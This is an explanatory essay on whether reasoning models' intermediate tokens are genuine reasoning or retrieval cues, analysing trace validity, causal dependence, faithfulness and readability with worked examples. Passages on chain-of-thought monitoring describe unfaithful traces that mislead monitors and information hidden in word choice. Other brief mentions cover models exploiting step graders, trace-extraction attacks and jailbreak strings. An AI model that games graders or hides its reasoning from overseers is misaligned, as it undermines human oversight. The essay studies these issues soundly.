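# Whether the intermediate tokens of reasoning models are reasoning or retrieval cues

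## What reasoning models write before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of text before it answers a question. The text tends to look like a person's scratch work. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes drops the approach and starts over. Models that write such text get more answers right, most clearly in mathematics and programming, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all sell them. Researchers disagree about why the text helps. Some think it is the model's reasoning, while others think it mostly lets the model do more computation. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that it works as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. They want their field to stop calling it thought.

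The text that a reasoning model generates between the question and its final answer has several names, such as chain of thought, reasoning trace and thinking. Most of these names imply that the text is reasoning. The neutral term is intermediate tokens, and a single sequence of them is a trace.

### Tokens, forward passes and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. To continue a text, it runs the tokens so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so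 a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes.

A sentence that the model just generated enters the next pass in the same way as a question that a user typed. Kambhampati and colleagues emphasize that the pass after a given token differs from the pass before it only by that one extra token in the input. This is true of a standard model, but later passes can also use the activations that the network computed at earlier positions. Those activations depend only on the tokens, so they don't form a separate hidden memory. Still, each token adds a position where computation happens, and later passes can use the results even if the token itself is only a dot.

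The prompt, trace and answer must all fit in the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer together.

### From scratchpads to prompts

Every forward pass of a standard model goes through the same number of layers, so a model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before its answer begins, however hard the problem is. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed getting around this limit, without changing the model's design, by letting the model first write intermediate results into a "scratchpad".

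Their simplest case was addition. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they trained it on text in which the working came before the answer. The first line records that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1. The next records that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8 and carries nothing, and the answer, 86, comes after that. (They put spaces between the digits so that each would be its own token.) Given a new problem, the trained model generates the working itself. Each finished line stays in the context, so the model can read the carry from there instead of tracking it within a single forward pass.

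The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. Test sums of those lengths are *in distribution*, meaning they resemble the training problems, while sums of nine and ten digits are *out of distribution*. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models did better. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a model given only four worked examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model with dedicated training. But when Nye and colleagues trained a model on just 374 real programming tasks and asked it to predict what programs would output, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without.

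These scratchpads contained correct steps, because people had chosen the algorithm and a program could write out its steps. The experiments therefore showed that correct steps help, but did not show what effect incorrect steps would have.

Within weeks, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that very large models needed no special training for this. The researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt before the real question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but the worked example also included the steps, that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked one it wrote out the two steps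 and got 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the technique raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces that ended in a right answer and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct, which helps explain why people took such text for reasoning from the start. They then tried having the model write dots in place of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. In both cases, accuracy was about the same as without any trace. The models had not been trained to use dots or late explanations, so these results bear more on prompting than on what a model could learn to do.

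Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and accuracy with one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Their procedure makes the feedback visible by using two stages. The model first generates some text, then receives the question, that text and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" as a new prompt, which Kojima and colleagues call "self-augmented". The comparison is about as clean as any in the field, because the model and questions stay the same and only the trace is added. However, on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

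### Training with an outcome reward

In all of this work, people had to ask for the steps or supply them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote them unprompted. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy kept rising as it used more computation per question. The two models differ in their training as well as in their traces, so the gap does not measure the effect of the trace alone.

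OpenAI did not publish its recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and it is the best place to see how such training works. For its first model, R1-Zero, the loop ran like this:

1. Take a batch of 32 questions with checkable answers.
2. Have the model generate 16 outputs for each question. Each output is a trace followed by an answer.
3. Score every output by rule. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one; for programming, it runs the code against test cases.
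4. Adjust the model's parameters so that outputs with high scores become likelier and outputs with low scores less likely. Repeat.

The algorithm for the last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each output's reward *r* with those of the other outputs for the same question: advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, no output has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Phrases of apparent insight also appeared in the traces, including a now-famous "aha moment".

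This loop does not check individual steps. It assigns one advantage to the whole output, so a trace that makes a mistake in its third line and recovers by luck is reinforced as much as a clean derivation, and a careful derivation that ends in a copying error is discouraged. DeepSeek deliberately based the reward on the final answer "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. It also avoided using a second neural network to grade the steps, since in its experience models learn to exploit such graders. Kambhampati and colleagues write that this kind of outcome reward comes with "no guarantees of trace correctness".

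Some parts of DeepSeek's training do apply to the trace. R1-Zero was also rewarded for putting its trace between the right markers, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Its traces mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the final model, R1, with thousands of examples in a conversational style. It also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek used a safety grader to check R1's whole output, including the trace, for harmful content. These measures affect how the trace looks and what it may contain, but none of them tests whether one line follows from the one before.

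Training that rewards only correct answers may still produce correct steps, even if nobody checks them, because correct steps may well be the most reliable way to reach a correct answer. But this is a guess about what training finds, and someone has to inspect the traces to confirm it.

### Raw traces, summaries and tool calls

A raw trace is ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Special tokens mark the start of a trace, and a program uses them to keep what follows off the user's screen. The words between the markers come from the same vocabulary as the answer.

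Under a heading like "thinking", users of commercial products usually see a summary of the trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the task never receives it. The summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer, and a reader who finds it clear and sensible has learned little about the trace itself. People in the field also blur the distinction. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the company had released the chain of thought, but it had released a rewritten summary that two human experts prepared with the help of another model.

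Tool calls also differ from traces, because a program outside the model has to process them. A model asked about the weather in Paris may generate a trace, then a request to a weather service, and then, once the service returns 20°C and sun, an answer. The request has to name a real function and fill in its fields properly, or the service can't act on it. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such calls from their argument because the calls must have a meaning outside the model.

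As of late 2026, the three best-known American developers all withhold raw traces. OpenAI offers optional summaries. Google returns "thought summaries" through its developer interface but charges for the full trace. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw text, and its newest models omit even the summary unless a developer requests it. When o1 came out, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unedited trace that its own staff could monitor. Competition has since become a more prominent concern. Rivals can train their own models on another company's traces, a practice called distillation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranks this among the most urgent threats of its kind. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected traces succeeded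 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. In the same tests, student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss still expose their raw traces, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes for the latter. Outside researchers mostly have to work with models like these or with small ones they train themselves. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed conceded that failures in such models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

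### Agreement that traces help, and four accounts of why

No one in the dispute denies the gain in accuracy. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is skeptical of many claims about AI reasoning, told Quanta Magazine, "It works. It improves things." Kambhampati and colleagues call the improvement beyond dispute. Researchers disagree about the cause, and there are four main explanations.

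- **Reasoning in text.** The steps follow from one another and the answer follows from the steps, much as when a person works on paper; this is Bubeck's view.
- **Extra computation.** Each added token brings another forward pass, and the additional processing helps whatever the token happens to say.
- **Retrieval cue.** The trace fills the context with material that makes a good answer a likelier continuation, through what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval from the training data.
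- **Reasoning in hidden activations.** The work that settles the answer goes on in the numbers inside the network, and the text records it partly or not at all.

The accounts can overlap. A model could carry out some steps in text and others in its activations, and writing a step also takes a forward pass. The fourth account has also recently become relevant to model design. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that sends data through some layers several times before producing a token. The amount of computation per token need not be fixed in such a model, and according to Fortune, some of the reasoning steps are not written out. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the engineering of language models, left open whether the design has anything to do with hiding chains of thought.

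## Four different questions to ask of a trace

Someone who doubts that a trace is reasoning may mean that its steps are wrong, that the model would have given the same answer without it, that it misreports how the model got there, or that no reader could follow it. These are separate complaints, but people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others. Each complaint concerns a different property:

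- Trace validity is whether the written steps are a correct derivation of the answer for the problem posed.
- Causal dependence is whether changing the trace changes the answer.
- Faithfulness is whether the trace truly reports what led the model to its answer.
- Readability is whether a person can follow the trace and learn something true from it.

A word problem about manatees shows that none of these guarantees another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example, taken from iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated school word problems. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

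All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means subtracting 23 until the result lies between 0 and 22. The benchmark's own trace runs:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

The answer is 14, and the walruses are a distraction.

### Validity

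The program that generates these problems records what every quantity depends on, so another program can check a trace line by line. Puduppully and colleagues' checker tests that a trace uses only names it has already defined, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right (21 × 16 = 15 would fail), and that the last step defines the quantity in the question.

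If one letter changes, so that the fourth line reads m = A + w, m is still 16 and z is still 14, because A and Q are both 21. Every equation is true and the answer is right, but the line adds the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, and that sum is not the number of anything in the problem, so the checker rejects it. The paper's models made this kind of error on problems longer than the ones they were trained on.

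The checker itself can miss errors, because it ignores which operation combines the quantities. In another problem, a model read all the right quantities in its last step but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. It answered 22 instead of 20, and the trace passed. A stricter checker would have caught this. But even a fully correct trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model generates the answer afterwards and could give a different number from the one in the trace's last line.

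### Causal dependence

Suppose the manatee problem comes with a note that a professor guessed 14. The model takes 14 from the note and then writes the benchmark's trace without a mistake. The trace is valid, but the model did not use it to get the answer. This can happen without a hint on a problem this small, because a model that Puduppully and colleagues trained to write no trace solved 98.2% of problems with the same number of operations.

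A reader who has only the transcript can't distinguish this case from one in which every line contributed to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the general point that dependence "cannot be read off transcripts alone", so researchers have to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

For example, we can stop the model after its first line, change w = 18 to w = 5, and let it continue. A model that works from the written line will get A = 8, Q = 8, m = 13 and z = 12, and will answer 12. If it answers 14, either it never used the line or it went back to the question and corrected the value without mentioning it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility silent error correction in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They give the example of a trace that states a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses 13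 without comment.

The choice of edit matters too. Replacing Q + w with A + w changes no number, so the answer would still be 14 even if the model used every line. A model that ignored the first four lines and copied the 14 from the fifth would depend on its trace only for that number.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two tests that are easily confused. Cutting a trace short or removing steps tests whether the model needs the trace, while inserting an error tests whether a wrong trace leads to a wrong answer. The results can differ, since a model might be able to solve the manatee problem without a trace and still answer 12 when the error w = 5 is inserted into one.

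### Faithfulness

In the professor case, the trace is unfaithful as well as idle, because it presents five calculations as the source of an answer that came from the note. But a trace can be idle and still faithful. If the model worked out all five quantities in its activations while processing the question, then wrote them down as it had computed them, the trace would be a true account even though deleting it would not change the answer.

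The reverse is also possible in principle. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a model that needs the extra forward passes it gets from generating a trace, although the words in the trace don't reflect the computation in those passes. Deleting the trace would spoil the answer, even though its text would mislead a reader about how the model reached that answer.

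A faithful trace can also be invalid. If the model did add A to w, then "m = A + w" is a true report of a mistake. Barez and colleagues accept this, writing that faithfulness does not strictly require sound reasoning because a model can reason incorrectly. (A paragraph later they list soundness among four conditions that they call jointly necessary, which seems inconsistent.) Their definition also requires causal dependence, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) defines a faithful process as one that is both procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer. On either definition, the true but unused account above is unfaithful. A finding that traces are "unfaithful" may therefore mean that they are untrue, invalid or unused, depending on the definition.

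Jia and colleagues state part of the idea in terms of information. For a prompt P, trace T and answer Y, the trace is sufficient if H(Y | T), the uncertainty left about the answer once you know the trace, is low. It is complete if I(P; Y | T) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt gives no further information about the answer once you know the trace. If the professor guessed 9 and the model writes the same trace, ending in z = 14, but then answers 9, the trace is incomplete because only the prompt explains the 9. If the professor guesses 14, the trace and answer agree, so you can't detect the omission from that transcript. Jia and colleagues add a third condition, causal dependence, which they call necessity, and describe the three as logically independent.

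One of their own results fits this. They compared two models on questions with hints, and the model that more often acknowledged following the hint shifted its answer less when they blocked access to its trace. They attribute this to a bias in that measure of dependence on the trace, and another of their measures ranked the models as they expected. Still, acknowledging a hint is different from relying on a trace, and a model that does more of one need not do more of the other.

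Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) argues that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers instead look for contradictions in models' behavior. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y, and then whether Y is bigger than X. If a model systematically answers no to both and changes its argument to suit, its arguments probably didn't produce its answers. Passing such a test is necessary but, as they say, not sufficient for a trace to be faithful.

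### Readability

Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the manatee trace. They shuffled the tokens of its first two sentences into a block that begins "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum Def Salt" and left the other three sentences alone. The block is unreadable but still contains the values 18 and 21. If a model takes those values from the block, and deleting the block makes its answer wrong, then the answer depends on text that no one can read. This could realistically happen, because models trained on traces scrambled to this degree did far better on longer problems than a model trained without traces.

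*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that bilingual models were more accurate on a set of mathematics problems when free to mix English and Chinese than when restricted to one language. For someone who reads only English, the more useful trace is therefore harder to read, even though it isn't scrambled. A bilingual reader would have no such trouble, so readability depends on the reader as well as the text.

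A valid trace can also be unreadable. Emmons and colleagues score legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed), each from 0 to 4. Encoding the benchmark's manatee trace in Base64, for example, could give it a score of 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

At the other extreme is a swapped trace, which is well formed but belongs to a different problem. When a model trained on such traces was asked how many bones a shark has in one iGSM problem, it wrote three well-formed lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the correct answer, 11. Those lines could equally precede the manatee answer. They would score well on Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale, which ignores whether the text is informative, but they aren't readable as defined here, because a reader learns nothing true about sharks or manatees from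 them.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) complain in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers also define legibility in other ways. They measure it by how often a weaker model reaches the right answer when given only part of a stronger model's trace. The choice of measure makes a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues, but Roytburg and colleagues ranked it eleventh of twelve models at helping weaker ones, even though it was the most accurate. The two groups used different problem sets, which could explain the gap, but more likely the model's traces are easy to follow and skip steps that a weaker model can't supply.

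The table collects six versions of the manatee case. The model answers 14 in all of them.

| What the model writes, and where 14 came from | Valid | Answer depends on it | Faithful | Readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct trace; 14 came from the professor's note | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Correct trace; the model had already computed the same steps in its activations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
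| Trace with m = A + w, which is what the model really computed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct trace in Base64, which the model works from | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scrambled block, from which the model picks up 18 and 21 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trace about canned broth | No | Unknown without a test | No | No |

For any two of the properties, some row has the first without the second and another has the second without the first.

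### Corrupting the training data and corrupting a trace

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from corrupted-trace experiments, in which researchers deliberately make traces wrong or irrelevant. They can do this at two different points.

A researcher can swap traces before training by pairing the manatee problem with the canned-broth trace and the answer 14, swapping the traces of all the other problems too, and training a new model on the result. If the new model answers well, a model can learn to solve such problems without meaningful traces. Puduppully and colleagues' swapped-trace model solved 96.5% of problems the same size as the manatee problem.

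A trace can also be changed while a trained model is answering, as with the change from w = 18 to w = 5. This tests what that particular model relies on.

A result of the first kind doesn't settle the second question, because changing the training data changes what the model learns. The content of a swapped trace never helps with the problem, so training can only favor other ways of reaching the answer, perhaps directly from the question or through the extra computation that irrelevant tokens allow. A model trained on correct traces can instead learn to derive each line from the lines before it. The two models may score almost the same on small problems even if only one uses the content of its trace.

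Kambhampati and colleagues describe training additional models on irrelevant traces, but Quanta Magazine's account of the work sounds as if they swapped the traces inside a working model. According to the magazine, Kambhampati's lab showed that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not degrade its performance on a formal task.

Corrupting a trace at answer time has its own weaknesses. A line that contradicts the question is unlike most of the model's training data, so a wrong answer may reflect confusion more than ordinary reliance on the trace, and a right answer may mean the model corrected the error without writing the correction down. The result also can't show what different training would have produced. A model that fails without its trace might have learned to answer without one if it had been trained differently.

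### Which question each side is asking

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pointed to a solved mathematical problem and told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". A correct proof is strong evidence of what the model can do but much weaker evidence about the trace, since a right answer is compatible with every row of the table. Melanie Mitchell made a claim about faithfulness when she told the magazine that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model, and a claim about causal dependence when she said that much of the text can be taken out.

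People who want to monitor AI systems by reading their traces need those traces to have several properties. Davies and Bearman set three separate requirements, all of which must hold. The model must need its trace for complex work, people must be able to read the trace, and the trace must be faithful. They add that no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness, in which they include information hidden in the choice of words. Emmons and colleagues set faithfulness aside and ask whether, on tasks too hard to do without a trace, the trace contains the necessary steps and a person can follow them. Validity matters less for monitoring, because a trace with faulty logic can still reveal a plan to do harm. Puduppully and colleagues object that a model may need its trace even when the trace contains the wrong derivation, which would mislead a monitor that took it literally.

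Kambhampati and colleagues say their reservations are "only about ascribing end user interpretability" to the tokens, which is a question of readability. They also ask whether the solution follows logically from the prompt and trace, which is a question of validity. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model from their reservations, and speculate that the tokens act as a kind of scaffold. Their view therefore requires causal dependence, since text that makes a correct answer more likely must affect the answer.

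In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that any readable meaning may be a coincidence of the training data, and that the model may not be carrying out the computations its text describes. Invalid traces can't establish this claim about faithfulness, because a model that computes A + w and writes A + w has produced an invalid trace that matches its computation exactly. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, are more careful. They write that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning, and that their experiments do not measure whether a trace is a faithful record.

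## The hypothesis that the tokens are retrieval cues

The retrieval account is older than reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) contrasted language models with databases. A database indexes its records and returns them exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, a process the paper called approximate retrieval. Approximate retrieval explains why models mix and match to produce text that nobody wrote before, and why they can't guarantee an exact copy of a text they trained on.

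The paper calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, in the simplest case by counting what followed those words in a body of text. By this description, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is roughly a 3,001-gram model. But a table of counts would be useless at that length, because a passage of 3,000 words hardly ever occurs twice. The network therefore has to treat new contexts as similar to old ones, and most of the dispute is about what kind of similarity it uses. If approximate retrieval includes applying a known procedure to new numbers, it looks a lot like reasoning.

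For Kambhampati, reasoning must be "principled", so a shortcut that gives right answers doesn't count unless the system can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. A job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round may have worked out the answer or learned it from a list of interview questions. Kambhampati's group tried to distinguish reasoning from recall by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems, which sharply lowered GPT-4's scores.

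### From retrieving an answer to cueing one

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, extended the account to models that write before they answer. They call what these models write a derivational trace, a neutral term for the steps that a person, solver or model writes before a solution. They point out that a model like DeepSeek-R1 runs exactly as its base model does and that only its probabilities differ. Training with an outcome reward makes the base model's occasional successes more likely, until the model can solve problems in one try that used to take many. They describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

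It's not obvious what reasoning there was to compile. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it could not have supplied the steps. The steps must have come from the model's own attempts, which leaves open the original question of whether those attempts were reasoning.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis, which he described to Quanta Magazine in 2026, is that the trace adds material to the context window that makes an answer that looks like the product of reasoning more likely. He compared this to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words barely matter, though related ones may help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that something similar happens when models recall facts.

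But a person who mumbles to recover a name already knows the name. Nobody has memorized the product of two arbitrary four-digit numbers, so mumbling won't retrieve it. The 2026 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues gives a broader version of the hypothesis that avoids this problem. In this version, the model uses the trace to rework its context until the problem resembles those it trained on. For instance, it might turn a wordy puzzle into a textbook equation. People do this too, and we usually consider it part of solving the problem.

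### The prompt-augmentation inequality

The position paper also states the idea as a formula. For a given task there may be some added text, a prompt augmentation, such that

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

- T is the task prompt, for example the manatee problem.
- PA is the prompt augmentation, and the plus sign means adding it to the prompt.
- LLM(x) is the text that the model generates when given x.
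- Sol(y, T) means that y solves T, which a verifier can check.
- P is the probability of this, since models usually pick tokens partly at random.

In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. "Let's think step by step" is one such augmentation for many arithmetic problems. For a reasoning model, the right-hand side has to refer to the model answering without a trace, because otherwise LLM(T) would already contain one.

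The difficulty is finding a text that works for each task. If every task has one, there must be a function that takes a task and returns a suitable text, which logicians call a Skolem function. Kambhampati and colleagues write it as PA = f_θ(T, LLM), where PA is the added text, T is the task, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The function also depends on the model because a text that helps one model may do nothing for another. A reasoning model computes f itself by writing the text before it answers. A second model could also compute f, using any tokens that raise accuracy, readable or not. They cite jailbreaks, in which strings of apparent gibberish get a model to break its rules, as evidence that unreadable text can steer a model. They call the whole idea "speculative" and propose it as a direction for research.

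The inequality can't distinguish a cue from reasoning. Adding the correct derivation to the manatee problem makes the model more likely to answer 14, but adding the sentence "The answer is 14" would probably work even better. A hint, a similar worked example or a row of dots also satisfies the inequality if it helps at all. Almost any task that a model sometimes fails has a suitable augmentation, because the answer itself would work. So the formula amounts to little more than the claim that added text can help, which everyone in the dispute accepts.

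The function f receives only the task and the model. It may be able to choose a helpful text, such as a stock phrase, without working anything out. But perhaps the only texts that help on a new problem contain the problem's intermediate results, such as the 21 manatees per marsh and 16 organs per manatee. Computing f would then require most of the work of solving the problem. You could still call the trace a prompt augmentation, but the model would have had to reason to write it.

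### The argument in premises

Kambhampati has not set out the case as a formal argument, but his papers and the interview supply four premises:

1. A language model produces text by approximate retrieval from its training data.
2. A reasoning model is a language model with further training, so it works in the same way.
3. Given that training, describing a solution step by step is harder for the model than guessing the solution.
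4. Added text can make a correct answer likelier without being a derivation of it.

From these premises he concludes that the trace probably helps as a cue. The last premise is the safest, since a suitably trained model can benefit even from a string of dots, but it shows only that traces could be cues. Whether the cue account is more likely than its rivals depends on the other premises.

#### Whether models retrieve

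Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind particular outputs. They gave each of two models from the company Cohere 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, which the models answered step by step. For each output, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered its probability. (The exact method would be to remove a document and train the model again, which nobody can afford to do 5 million times.)

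The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The absence of answers from the sample doesn't fully explain this, because documents outside the top 500 contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions. The influential documents tended to show how to do that type of problem. For all 20 questions in which the larger model calculated the slope of a line, documents with the formula or code for it ranked in the top 100. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval".

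They studied only a sample of the training data, and they concede that the models might depend on rare documents outside it. That seems unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. More importantly, Kambhampati never claimed that models look up finished answers, and rebuilding a slope calculation from many others fits his 2024 definition quite well. The experiment counts against retrieval of answers but is compatible with approximate retrieval of procedures. And a model that finds the right procedure, applies it to new numbers and gets the right result has done much of what people mean by working something out.

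#### Whether steps are harder than guesses

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that describing the steps is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". Multiplication is a counterexample, at least for small models. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. A model trained only on questions and answers got under 1% right, and a larger one did no better. They trained another model on examples with the working written out, then removed the working bit by bit until only the question and answer remained, and this model scored 100% without writing any steps.

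Guessing was harder to learn here, and the written steps made it learnable. The contrast may be smaller in larger models, since Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after training on the task. They also examined the internals of their successful model and found that it multiplied pairs of digits, stored the products at earlier positions and retrieved them later. Two networks of the same design came to work very differently because their training differed, which undermines the inference that networks of the same kind work in the same way.

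Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer a reason why steps can be easier. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen often in place of one it has hardly seen. If B carries all of A's influence on C, then

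P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

and the model may have good estimates of everything on the right while its direct estimate of the left is poor. Prystawski and colleagues proved, for a simple chain of variables, that going through the intermediate ones gives less biased estimates. They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables. Each training example showed only a cluster of neighboring variables, and some pairs never appeared together. Asked about such a pair, a model did better if it first generated the variables that connect them. Irrelevant variables didn't help, which is awkward for the idea that the words barely matter. Steps also brought no substantial gain when the training examples showed nearly all the variables at once.

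In these experiments, each step is a familiar association that approximate retrieval would supply, but the whole chain reaches a conclusion that was not in the data. So retrieval and reasoning can coexist. The theorem also provides, for a toy world, a theory that causally connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, which the position paper said was lacking. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a more general theoretical paper, likewise treats written steps as a way to break a hard-to-learn task into parts that can be easy to learn.

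Kambhampati may have meant something narrower. He said that describing what the model is doing is harder, and a model can carry out steps without describing them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The person would write whatever they need for the next round, so the words may leave out most of the work and may mean nothing to a visitor. Their other example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. You need all the earlier numbers to compute the next, but the list doesn't show the method.

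Levy and colleagues treat the tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information needed to continue it. This view rivals the cue account because it holds that the model computes with what it wrote, even if it uses a private code. It also exposes a gap in the argument that traces are not derivations. Describing one's own processing may well be harder than guessing, but the argument works only if carrying out the steps is also harder than guessing, and the evidence from multiplication and from Prystawski's artificial worlds suggests that it often isn't.

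### The inference horizon

Kambhampati thinks that training extends a model's competence to longer problems, but only up to a limit, the inference horizon. He thinks that more examples and cleverer reward signals have extended this horizon unevenly in newer models, and that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm".

A horizon alone doesn't show this, because a model's accuracy can fall with length even when it applies the right algorithm. If it gets 1% of steps wrong and never corrects itself, it will finish 50 steps without error about 60% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time. Accuracy per step would be a better test. It should stay roughly level as problems grow past the training sizes if the model has learned the rule, but drop near the largest training size if the model depends on resemblance to training examples.

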